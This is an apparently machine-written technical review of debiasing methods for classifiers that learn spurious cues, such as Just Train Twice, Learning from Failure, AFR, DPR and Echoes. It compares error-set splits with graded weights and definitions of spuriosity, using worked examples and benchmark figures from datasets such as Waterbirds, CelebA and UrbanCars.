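# Debiasing by Ranking Training Samples on Spurious Cues Versus Splitting Them in Two

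## Spurious cues, groups and the two steps of debiasing

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. It learns from a training set of labeled examples, which often contain regularities that have little to do with the class. Most photographs of otters, for instance, also show water. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) explain in *Spuriosity Rankings* that a classifier may come to associate water with the label "otter" and then make more mistakes on otters out of the water.

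Water is a *spurious cue* here, a feature that co-occurs with a class in the training data but does not determine the class. The otter's fur is a *core feature*, one that belongs to the class itself. The same feature can be spurious for one class and core for another. For example, water is a spurious cue for otters but a core feature of the class "lakeshore". Debiasing methods try to make a classifier rely on core features even though the spurious cue would predict the correct class for most of the training data.

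### Why ordinary training learns the cue

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over the training set. A sample's loss grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand. A model that uses only the ground to classify these images already gets 90% of them right. The cows on sand and the camels on grass discourage the model from relying on the ground, but there are few of them and each image has the same weight in the average.

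Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, found that a frequent cue does damage only when it is also easier to learn than the class. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which nearly every image has the colour typical of its digit. A network trained on this set to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour instead, the correlation was just as strong, but accuracy was 99.97%, almost the same as with unbiased data.

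Training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because large networks can memorize the exceptions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used ERM to train networks on three datasets that contain spurious cues. The networks classified at least 99.9% of the training samples correctly, even in the categories where the usual correlation fails, but did badly on new samples from those categories.

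### Groups and worst-group accuracy

To measure the failure, researchers divide the data into *groups* of samples that share a class label and the same values of the spurious attributes. The cows and camels form four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A sample is *bias-aligned* if the usual cue for its class is present, like a cow on grass, and *bias-conflicting* if the cue is absent or belongs to another class, like a cow on sand. Nam and colleagues call a sample bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the cue would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule would misclassify it.

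*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. These are the test results that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with ERM under standard settings:

| Dataset | Class to predict | Spurious cue | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% | 56 of 4,795 |
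| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% | 1,387 of 162,770 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 82.5% | 65.7% | 1,521 of 206,175 |

Average accuracy stays high because the failing groups are so small. On Waterbirds, a model could misclassify every member of the smallest group and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy. The exact worst-group accuracy under ERM depends on training settings. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports 74.9% on Waterbirds, about fifteen points more than Sagawa and colleagues report. A method's gain over ERM therefore means little unless both accuracies come from the same setup.

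### The benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The exceptions are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and the average accuracy weights each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training set.

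Two debiasing tasks use CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 attributes per image. In the older task, the model predicts hair colour and gender is the spurious cue, with blond men making up about 1% of the data. *Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023) introduced a harder version in which the model must recognize smiling and both gender and age are spurious cues. Its training set has 8,000 images, in which each cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, and its test set has 1,000 images, with 125 in each of the eight groups. In the paper's illustration, a young woman's face is aligned with both cues, a young man's with one and an old man's with neither, and the error rate rises in that order.

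Papers compute average accuracy in the smiling task in two ways. Hu and colleagues count every group equally and report 76.0% for ERM, with 36.0% for the worst group. Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Sebra*, weight the groups by their frequency in training and report 96.4%. Most of the difference is due to the weighting.

UrbanCars also has two cues at once. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, pasted cars onto city or country backgrounds and put a second object beside each car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars (sedans, hatchbacks) from country cars (trucks, vans). Each cue agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. The appendix to the conference version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), puts the training set at 8,000 images and ERM's average accuracy at 97.6%. It also gives the drop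 from that average when one or both cues are unusual, which is enough to work out the accuracy for each combination:

| Background | Co-occurring object | Share of training set | Images | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 90.25% | 7,220 | 99.2% |
| Unusual | Usual | 4.75% | 380 | 82.3% |
| Usual | Unusual | 4.75% | 380 | 86.4% |
| Unusual | Unusual | 0.25% | 20 | 28.4% |

The model scores 13 to 17 points lower when one cue is missing and about 71 points lower when both are, far more than the two separate drops combined. The gaps in the appendix by Kappiyath and colleagues imply an average of 28.4% for the two groups that lack both cues. The worst group cannot score above that average, so the 33.2% they report for it cannot come from the same runs.

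BAR, short for Biased Action Recognition, consists of real photographs. Nam and colleagues introduced it with six actions (climbing, diving, fishing, racing, throwing and vaulting), each tied to a typical setting, such as rock walls for climbing and the sky for vaulting. The test images all break this pairing, so plain test accuracy measures debiasing. The dataset is small: *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) lists 1,941 training and 654 test images. Its versions differ in their share of bias-conflicting training images. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) reports that ordinary training on the version with 1% bias-conflicting images gives an accuracy of 68.0% overall, 85.5% for racing and 48.4% for throwing.

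MultiNLI is the only text dataset among the six. Given two sentences, the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers often used words such as "never" and "nothing" when they wrote the contradictions, so negation is the spurious cue. The smallest group contains pairs in which the second sentence has a negation but follows from the first.

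Unlike the other datasets, ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, has cues that nobody designed and no labels for them. Wang and colleagues examined 5,000 pairs, each made up of a class and a feature that matters for it, and judged the feature spurious in 630 of them, across 357 classes. Li and colleagues found that many training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When they overlaid a similar watermark on all the test images, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Researchers test for the watermark, background and texture cues separately, using altered ImageNet images and collections of artistic renditions.

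### Identifying the cue, then changing the training

Debiasing would be much easier if every training image came with its group label, but such labels are expensive, and often nobody knows in advance which cues to label. Methods that don't use group labels usually have two steps, as Kappiyath and colleagues describe. They first identify which samples carry the cue, then change the training accordingly. There are four common choices for the second step.

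The simplest method is *reweighting*, which gives bias-conflicting samples a larger weight in the average loss or shows them to the model more often. Another method is to discard samples until all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images, but it still achieved 89.1% worst-group accuracy in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues.

*Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization) changes the objective. If L(g) is the average loss in group g and p(g) is the group's share of the training set, ERM minimizes the sum of p(g) × L(g) over all groups, whereas group DRO minimizes the largest L(g), whatever the group's size. Sagawa and colleagues found that this change alone left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1%, because a large network can push the training loss of every group close to zero. Adding a strong penalty on large network weights, which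 prevents this, raised the accuracy to 86.7%.

*Last-layer retraining* keeps the ERM-trained network and refits only its final linear classifier, using a small set in which all groups are equally large. It works because ERM often learns the core features too but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no bias-conflicting images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. On standard Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

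*Contrastive learning* works on representations, the lists of numbers a network computes for each sample just before its final layer. Training pulls the representations of chosen pairs together and pushes those of other pairs apart. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, a cow on grass should end up close to a cow on sand and far from a camel on grass, so that the ground is no longer informative.

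All four depend on the output of the first step, but the training data alone cannot determine which feature is spurious. Alavi (2026) makes this point in *Peel, Don't Whack*, drawing on earlier work by Lin and colleagues. In BAR, for example, the same photographs and labels could equally be used to train a model to recognize places, as *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) remarks. Every method therefore needs some assumption or outside help. Many assume that the cue is easier to learn than the class. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, most also tune their settings on a small validation set with group labels, so "without group labels" usually refers only to the training set.

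Another question is whether the first step should return two sets, several groups or an ordering. In UrbanCars, for example, an urban car on a forest road next to a fire hydrant has one of the usual cues but lacks the other. A method that splits the training set in two must put this image either with the 7,220 that have both cues or with the 20 that have neither. A method that forms several groups can keep it separate, but may not indicate which groups contain more of the cues. A method that orders the images of each class by *spuriosity*, the degree to which they contain the spurious cues common in that class, would place it somewhere in the middle.

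## Two-way splits and graded weights

A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass will misclassify most cows on sand, so its errors can stand in for the missing group labels. Several methods train such a model first, check how well it does on each training sample, and use the results to train a second model. Some record only whether each prediction was right or wrong, while others use the probability the first model gave the correct class.

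### Splitting the training set by errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, split the training set in this way:

1. Train a first model with ERM for T epochs, or passes through the training set. T should be small enough that the model has learned the cue but has not yet memorized the exceptions.
2. Collect the *error set* E, which consists of all the training samples that the first model misclassifies.
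3. Train a second model on the full training set, but count every sample in E λ times.

If ℓ(i) is the loss on sample i, the second model minimizes

λ × (sum of ℓ(i) over the samples in E) + (sum of ℓ(i) over all other samples).

The best values of T and λ vary a lot between datasets. Liu and colleagues chose 60 epochs and a factor of 100 for Waterbirds, one epoch and a factor of 50 for the hair-colour task on CelebA, and two epochs and a factor of 6 for MultiNLI.

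On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group where ERM does worst. But it was far from a clean set of bias-conflicting images. Liu and colleagues reported how over-represented each group was, which is enough to work out the approximate composition:

| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1–2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% |
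| Landbirds on water | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 19% |

More than half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds on any background make up only 23% of the training set. Removing these bias-aligned images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a different one from the same group barely changed the accuracy (86.0%). On Waterbirds, the mix of groups in the error set therefore mattered more than which images the first model picked from each group.

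### Graded weights

*Learning from Failure* is a year older than Just Train Twice and has no error set. Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side, one that they deliberately bias and one that they want to debias. To bias the first network, they replace the ordinary loss, −log p, with *generalized cross-entropy*:

GCE(p) = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary loss. For larger q, each sample's influence on the network's updates is multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, a sample at p = 0.95 keeps 97% of its influence, but a sample at p = 0.05 keeps only 22%. Training therefore emphasizes the samples the network already classifies well, which early on are mostly the bias-aligned ones.

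The second network uses the ordinary loss, but each sample has a weight that Nam and colleagues call its relative difficulty:

W = L(biased) / (L(biased) + L(debiased))

L(biased) and L(debiased) are the sample's ordinary losses under the two networks. W is close to 1 when the biased network does much worse on the sample than the debiased one, and close to 0 when it does much better. Weighting samples by W raised accuracy to 74.0% on the version of Colored MNIST where ERM reached 50.3%.

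Kappiyath and colleagues describe both Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure as methods that sort the data into two groups. Just Train Twice does this. Learning from Failure uses the concepts of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples, but its sample weight W can take any value between 0 and 1, and no threshold divides the samples.

Two later methods have graded weights as well. *Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, trains an ordinary ERM model on 80% of the training set. It then applies this model to the remaining 20% and gives each of those samples a weight proportional to

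β × exp(−γ × p),

where p is again the probability of the correct class and β is one divided by the number of samples in the sample's class. The setting γ determines how steeply the weight rises as p falls. With these weights, AFR retrains only the last layer, adding a penalty that keeps it close to the original. At γ = 4.4, the four Waterbirds groups each carried between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the images range from 1% to 73%.

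*Disagreement-probability resampling* (DPR) comes from Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*. It draws training samples at random, and the chance of drawing sample i is

r(i) = (1 − p(i)) / (sum of 1 − p(j) over all training samples j).

DPR takes the probabilities from a first model, which it biases with generalized cross-entropy, and adjusts them with a temperature setting that makes them more or less extreme. The formula follows from the goal of minimizing the larger of two average losses, one over the bias-aligned samples and one over the bias-conflicting samples, which is similar to the goal of group DRO. As long as the model does worse on the bias-conflicting samples, this means minimizing their average loss. That average equals a weighted sum of losses over the whole training set, where each weight is proportional to the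 probability that the sample is bias-conflicting. This probability is unknown, so Han and colleagues substitute 1 − p, the probability that the biased model's prediction differs from the label. They also start the second model as a copy of the biased one so that it does worse on the bias-conflicting samples at first.

This derivation assumes only two kinds of sample. A value of 0.5 for 1 − p means it is uncertain which kind a sample is, not that the image contains half of the cue. A graded weight can therefore look like a measure of spuriosity even though the theory behind it assumes a two-way split.

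### Four samples under both rules

Suppose the first model in a two-class task assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.05 to the correct class for four pictures of cows. The first picture might show a cow on lush grass, the second and third a cow on patchy grass, and the fourth a cow on sand. The table gives each picture's share of the total weight. The shares for Learning from Failure assume that the second network still assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct class for every picture. The shares for DPR use unadjusted probabilities.

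| Rule | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, λ = 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 3.7% | 24.6% | 28.5% | 43.2% |
| AFR, γ = 4.4 | 1.5% | 8.5% | 13.2% | 76.8% |
| DPR | 2.5% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 47.5% |

With two classes, a prediction is correct if the model gives the true class a probability above 0.5. Just Train Twice therefore gives the picture at 0.45 a hundred times the weight of the one at 0.55, although the model is almost equally unsure about both and retraining from a different random start could easily reverse them. It also gives the picture at 0.45 the same weight as the one at 0.05, where the model is confidently wrong. The graded rules instead change the weight gradually with the probability. DPR gives the picture at 0.45 only 1.2 times the weight of the one at 0.55, and gives the picture at 0.05 1.7 times the weight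 of the one at 0.45.

Graded weights can be more extreme than a split, however. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues tried values of γ up to 20. With γ at 20, the picture at 0.05 would receive more than 99.9% of the weight.

### Whether graded weights did better

These are the worst-group accuracies that Liu, Qiu, Han and their colleagues reported between 2021 and 2024. Only Group DRO uses group labels for the whole training set.

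| Method | Type | Waterbirds | CelebA, hair colour | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Equal weights | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Learning from Failure | Graded | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% |
| Just Train Twice | Split | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| AFR | Graded | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| DPR | Graded | – | 88.9% | – |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

The two-way split beat one graded method and lost to the other two. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the weights, because the methods also differ in many other ways. AFR, for instance, computes its weights on samples that were not used to train the first model and leaves most of the network unchanged. This also makes it much faster. On average, it took 6% longer than ERM, while Just Train Twice took 205% longer.

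Tests within a single method are more informative. Qiu and colleagues replaced AFR's exponential weighting formula with two others that also give more weight to poorly predicted samples, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed between 89.1% and 90.4%. The exact formula therefore hardly matters there.

Han and colleagues tested the components of DPR on BFFHQ, a face dataset in which the label is age, the cue is gender and only 0.5% of the training images are bias-conflicting. On bias-conflicting test images, the full method reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for ERM and 56.1% for Just Train Twice. Without random changes to colour and orientation, DPR's accuracy fell to 63.4%. When the second model did not start as a copy of the biased one, accuracy was 55.6%, no better than ERM, even though DPR still used graded sampling. Grading alone therefore can't explain most of DPR's lead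 on this dataset.

Some groups are also hard to balance with any weight of this kind. On CelebA, Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the best possible weights from the first model's predictions and the class label, but even this network could not give the four groups equal weight. Blond women are harder for the first model than most other faces, and they outnumber blond men by about 16 to 1, so weights that favour difficult blond faces go largely to women. Last-layer retraining with true group labels reached 86%, compared with 82.0% for AFR.

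Qiu and colleagues concluded that reweighting methods of any kind were unlikely to do as well as possible on CelebA without further information. DPR's 88.9% a year later suggests this was too pessimistic. DPR also uses only predictions and labels, but its predictions come from a deliberately biased first model, and it retrains the whole network.

### When to stop the first model

A graded weight preserves more of the first model's output than a split does, but both depend on whether that output reflects the cue. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) points out that how well a debiasing method works depends on how closely the bias it infers matches what the final model tends to learn. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this is also true of DPR.

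In Just Train Twice, the first model's stopping time matters most. The model misclassifies samples of every kind if it stops too early, and almost none of the training set if it stops too late. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs but dropped when Liu and colleagues moved towards 20 or 100.

There is some theory behind this window. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyzed a simplified network with two classes. If a fraction α of the training set is bias-aligned, their condition is

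(strength of the cue) × (2α − 1) > (strength of the core feature).

On Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so the cue would have to be about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. Under this condition, for a period at the start of training, the model's expected output gives every bias-aligned sample a loss below log 2 and every bias-conflicting sample a loss above it. A loss of log 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, which is where an error split divides the data. The proof shows that this period exists, but not when it ends on a real dataset.

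In practice, researchers choose the stopping time by trial and error, using a validation set with group labels. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for average rather than worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are below those of ERM in the table above, so without suitable validation data, the method can reduce worst-group accuracy relative to ERM. But the validation set can be small; 119 labeled images were enough on Waterbirds.

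Graded weights still need tuning. Learning from Failure fell even further in the same test, to 44.1% and 24.4%. AFR doesn't require choosing when to stop training the first model, but it does require a suitable γ. In a test with fixed settings, γ = 1 left worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at ERM's level, while γ = 4 raised it to 84.4%. On CelebA, γ = 2 gave 81.1% and γ = 8 only 61.0%. But AFR can work with very few labels. On Waterbirds, five labeled validation images were nearly as good as the full set.

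### When the first model memorizes the exceptions

*Echoes* began with the observation that deliberately biased models do not stay biased on their own training data. Hu and colleagues trained one model with ERM and one with generalized cross-entropy for 30 epochs on the CelebA smiling task and on UrbanCars, and measured each group's error rate after every epoch. The rates fell in every group, including those that lacked one or both cues. By the end, the ERM model misclassified almost none of the bias-conflicting CelebA faces. Once a model has memorized a bias-conflicting sample, its loss on that sample is as low as on a bias-aligned one, so a graded weight can't distinguish the two any better than an error split can.

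Stopping after one or two epochs doesn't solve the problem, because the model hasn't fully learned the cue by then and still misclassifies some bias-aligned samples. There are so many bias-aligned samples that even a low error rate on them is harmful. If the first model misclassifies 5% of the UrbanCars images that have both usual cues, this adds 361 bias-aligned images to the error set, while only 20 images in the whole training set have neither cue.

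Hu and colleagues therefore keep the biased model from learning the exceptions. In their method, Echoes, every sample starts with a weight of 1. After each epoch, Echoes halves the weight of each sample that the biased model misclassified, except in classes where the error rate is still high. Samples that the model keeps getting wrong soon have almost no influence on it. The second model, which trains at the same time, uses the inverse of these weights, adjusted so that all classes count equally. A series of right-or-wrong outcomes thus produces a graded weight. Before the class adjustment, a sample misclassified in three epochs has a weight of 8, and one misclassified in ten epochs has a weight of 1,024.

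This kept the biased model's error rate on bias-conflicting training samples high throughout. Worst-group accuracy rose from 36.0% to 58.7% on the smiling task and from 19.2% to 48.5% on UrbanCars. In the same comparison, Just Train Twice reached 38.7% and 33.3%, and Learning from Failure reached 35.5% and 35.7%. Hu and colleagues did not use group labels to choose the final model, which may explain why the older methods did poorly here. Echoes also lowered accuracy averaged over the groups from 76.0% to 69.5% on the smiling task.

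AFR avoids memorization more simply, by using samples in the second stage that the first-stage model was not trained on. But this leaves few exceptions for the second stage. A random fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains only about 11 of the 56 waterbirds on land.

A more recent proposal, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), uses memorization. It trains the first model to convergence, blurs every training image and flags those whose predictions change. The idea is that a memorized prediction depends on details of the individual image, so blurring should change it more easily than a prediction based on a shared cue. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the bias-conflicting images but at most 7.3% of the images in either bias-aligned group. Because the bias-aligned groups are much larger, only 169 of the 462 flagged images were bias-conflicting.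 Retraining with balanced weights still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true group labels. The method needs neither a stopping time nor group labels, but Kumar tested it on one dataset with a single training run. It is also a hard split, because it records only whether each prediction changes.

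## What spuriosity measures

The graded weights above depend on how a biased model performs on each sample, whereas spuriosity is a property of the sample itself. Papers that rank images by spuriosity calculate it in different ways, so which of two images has the higher spuriosity can depend on the method used.

### Four definitions

Wang and colleagues use *neural features*, the individual numbers in a trained network's representation of an image. Many of them respond to a recognizable pattern, such as water or flowers, and people decide which patterns are spurious for each class. If S(c) is the set of spurious features for class c, the spuriosity of image x is

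spuriosity(x, c) = (1 / |S(c)|) × sum over all i in S(c) of (r(i, x) − μ(i, c)) / σ(i, c).

Here |S(c)| is the number of features in the set, and r(i, x) is the activation of feature i, which measures how strongly the feature responds to the image. μ(i, c) and σ(i, c) are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over all images of the class. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation puts all features on the same scale. A standardized activation of 0 therefore means the image has a typical amount of the cue for its class, not that the cue is absent. For the 357 classes with known spurious features, the average covers fewer than two features per class. The other 643 ImageNet classes have no score.

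Kappiyath and colleagues define spuriosity as the fraction of all spurious attributes that a sample contains. An attribute is either present or not, so with two cues the fraction is 1, 1/2 or 0. The definition makes sense only if it counts the cues of the image's own class, although its literal wording covers the spurious attributes of the whole dataset. UrbanCars has four (city backgrounds, country backgrounds, urban objects and country objects), and every image contains exactly two. Under the literal wording, an urban car on a city street next to a fire hydrant would therefore have the same spuriosity as an urban car on a forest road next to a cow. Their method, Sebra, infers a ranking from the order in which a network learns the samples, rather than calculating the fraction directly. It assumes that samples with more spurious cues are easier to learn.

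*Spuriosity Rankings for Free* (Azizmalayeri, Abbasi and colleagues, 2023) gives a third definition. It uses OWL-ViT, an object detector that can search an image for anything named in text, to look for the labelled object, and treats low confidence as high spuriosity. One of its examples is a three-toed sloth that is hard to make out among the trees.

Spuriosity depends on how visible the core object is, and the calculation includes no spurious cue. An otter in full view in a lake would get a low spuriosity, even though water fills the picture. An otter half hidden behind rocks on dry land would get a high one. The detector's confidence varies with the cue only where the cue hides the object or leaves little room for it in the picture.

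In the fourth definition, a detector searches for the cue itself. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to test multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. A language model proposes possible cues for an object, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and each cue gets its own ranking. An image's score is the detector's highest confidence that the cue is present, or 0 if the detector doesn't find it. SpurLens then keeps the cue with the largest *spurious gap*, which is the accuracy on images at the high-spuriosity end of the ranking minus the accuracy at the low-spuriosity end. When people checked images from both ends, they agreed with the detector 93% of the time on one dataset and 90% on ImageNet. This supports using the scores to tell whether a cue is present, but not how much of it there is, because a detector can be just as confident about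 a narrow strip of road as about a wide street.

### Three images in different orders

Suppose that most cows in a training set stand on grass in daylight, and that three pictures of cows have the following standardized activations for these two cues:

| Image | Grass | Daylight | Average | Fraction of cues above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lush meadow at dusk | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Ordinary pasture by day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
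| Sandy ground at noon | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1/2 |

The average ranks the pasture last, because a large amount of one cue can make up for a lack of the other. Counting the cues with activations above zero ranks it first, because any amount above zero counts the same.

Both results are sensitive to small changes. If the two activations of 2 were 1.7, the average would also put the pasture first. If a cue counted as present only above 0.5, the pasture would contain neither cue and come last under both rules. Separate rankings for each cue would put the pasture in the middle both times, with the meadow first for grass and the sandy ground first for daylight. These numbers aren't enough to work out the ranking by Azizmalayeri and colleagues' method, which depends on how clearly the cow stands out.

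The definitions therefore make different assumptions about the cues:

| Definition | Strength of a cue | Number of cues | Importance of each cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | Counts, and can offset the lack of another cue | Only cues that people have identified | Equal for each standard deviation |
| Fraction of attributes | Irrelevant once the cue is present | Requires a complete list | Equal |
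| Poor visibility of the object | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Separate ranking for each cue | Detector's confidence | One at a time | Judged by the spurious gap |

The number of cues depends partly on how finely someone divides them. Kappiyath and colleagues point out that a background consists of lighting, sky, terrain and other elements, and that different neural features respond to each. If a list has three entries for the background and one for the object beside the car, the background has three quarters of the influence on both the average and the fraction.

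The assumption that all cues are equally important is also doubtful. Alavi analyzes a simplified linear classifier in which each cue has a *salience*, or strength of influence on the decision. The classifier is correct if the salience of the core feature, plus that of every cue that agrees with the label, exceeds the total salience of the cues that point to the other class. Suppose the core feature has a salience of 2, the background 3 and the co-occurring object 0.5. An image in which only the object or only the background is misleading has a fraction of 1/2. If the object is misleading, the difference is 2 + 3 − 0.5 = 4.5 and the classifier is right. If the background is misleading, the difference is 2 + 0.5 − 3 = −0.5 and the classifier is wrong.

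Kappiyath and colleagues also treat the cues unequally in their evaluation. Their reference ranking for UrbanCars and CelebA puts images with only the stronger cue before images with only the weaker one, although their definition of spuriosity would give both groups the same rank.

### Spurious for one class, core for another

Wang and colleagues calculate an image's spuriosity relative to a class because the same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. One neural feature in their ImageNet network responds to flowers. It is core for the class "daisy", since the flower is the object, but spurious for "monarch butterfly", since the flower is not part of the butterfly. A picture full of flowers can therefore have high spuriosity as a monarch, but the flowers don't count towards its spuriosity as a daisy.

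In ImageNet, 63.8% of the spurious features that Wang and colleagues found are also core for another class. Kappiyath and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that doesn't determine the label of any sample in the dataset. Under that definition, flowers could not be a spurious attribute in ImageNet, because they determine the label "daisy". The definition suits UrbanCars better, because none of its classes consists of cities or fire hydrants.

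The class also affects what counts as a large amount, because the formula compares each activation with the class average. The same amount of water could give a below-average score to a photo of an otter and an above-average score to a photo of an animal that people rarely photograph near water.

High spuriosity can make an image harder to classify. A car's body is a spurious feature for the class "car wheel" but a core feature for ImageNet's classes of cars. Wang and colleagues tested 89 models and found that, on average, accuracy on car wheels was 54.2 percentage points lower for images with the highest spuriosity than for those with the lowest. The spurious gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes they studied. A definition of spuriosity that ignores other classes can't predict this loss of accuracy, because the cue causes it by suggesting another class.

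### Correlation, difficulty and groups

The strength of a spurious correlation is a property of the dataset, not of a single image. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure it for a class y and a cue a as

B(y, a) = P(a | y) / P(a).

B is the share of images in the class that have the cue, divided by the share in the whole dataset. In UrbanCars, 95% of urban cars but only 50% of all cars appear in a city, so B is 1.9. B is the same whether a particular car is surrounded by skyscrapers or has a single tower in the distance.

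However, standardization lets the correlation influence the spuriosity score. Suppose a neural feature's activation is 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent. If 95% of the class has the cue, an image with it scores 0.23 and an image without it scores −4.36. If only 60% has the cue, the scores are 0.82 and −1.22. Lacking a very common cue lowers the average much more than lacking a less common one, although both count equally in the fraction.

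Difficulty differs from spuriosity because it also depends on the core feature. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through the centre of 100 training images, only 2% of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they chose the 100 images with the easiest core features, the trained network hardly relied on the line. When they chose the 100 with the hardest core features, the network misclassified almost all test images from another class when those images had the same line. Images with the same cue can therefore differ greatly in how much they increase the network's reliance on it.

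A single difficulty score mixes how hard the spurious part of an image is to learn with how hard the core part is. Fazla and Hashemi compared one such score, based on the error in a model's predicted probabilities, for networks trained on Waterbirds with and without the backgrounds, and the scores changed considerably. An ordinary-looking bird could seem more difficult than an unusual one just because of its background. Fazla and Hashemi therefore give each image a separate score for each part.

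Group membership is coarser than spuriosity in one way and finer in another. It puts a waterbird in front of the open sea in the same group as one beside a narrow pond, although the first picture contains much more water. But it separates urban cars that lack only the usual background from those that lack only the usual object, although the fraction is 1/2 for both.

Images within a group can also differ in ways that matter for training. Dharmasiri and colleagues selected small subsets of Waterbirds and of a version of UrbanCars, with the same number of images from each group. Choosing the most difficult images in each group led to similar or lower worst-group accuracy compared with choosing at random. In Just Train Twice, replacing images with others from the same group barely changed the accuracy, but Liu and colleagues replaced them at random and trained on the full dataset, so a few unusual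 images would have had less effect. Neither experiment measured how much of the cue each image contained, so they don't show whether differences in spuriosity within a group matter.

### Scores, orderings and tiers

Researchers use "fine-grained" for three kinds of output. A *score* gives each image a number, so the difference between two images can be measured. An *ordering* only ranks the images. *Tiers* are ranked sets of images, with all images in the same set tied.

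A ranking without ties is not always more informative than a few tiers, because it discards the distances between scores. Scores of 3.0, 2.9 and 0.1 produce the same ranking as scores of 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1, although the middle image is close to the first in one case and to the last in the other. Tiers can preserve this difference if their boundaries fall in the large gaps.

Most of the methods above use their scores only to choose a few sets of images, so an image's exact position within a set makes no difference. Wang and colleagues compare the 10 images at each end of a class's ranking to measure the spurious gap, and they take the 100 training images at the low-spuriosity end to retrain a classifier. Hosseini and colleagues also compare the two ends. Azizmalayeri and colleagues take sets of equal size from both ends and the middle, plus a random set.

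Sebra ranks each image by the epoch in which the network learns it, so many images can share a rank. The debiasing step needs these ties because it pairs each image with others of the same rank. A continuous weight orders the images within each rank.

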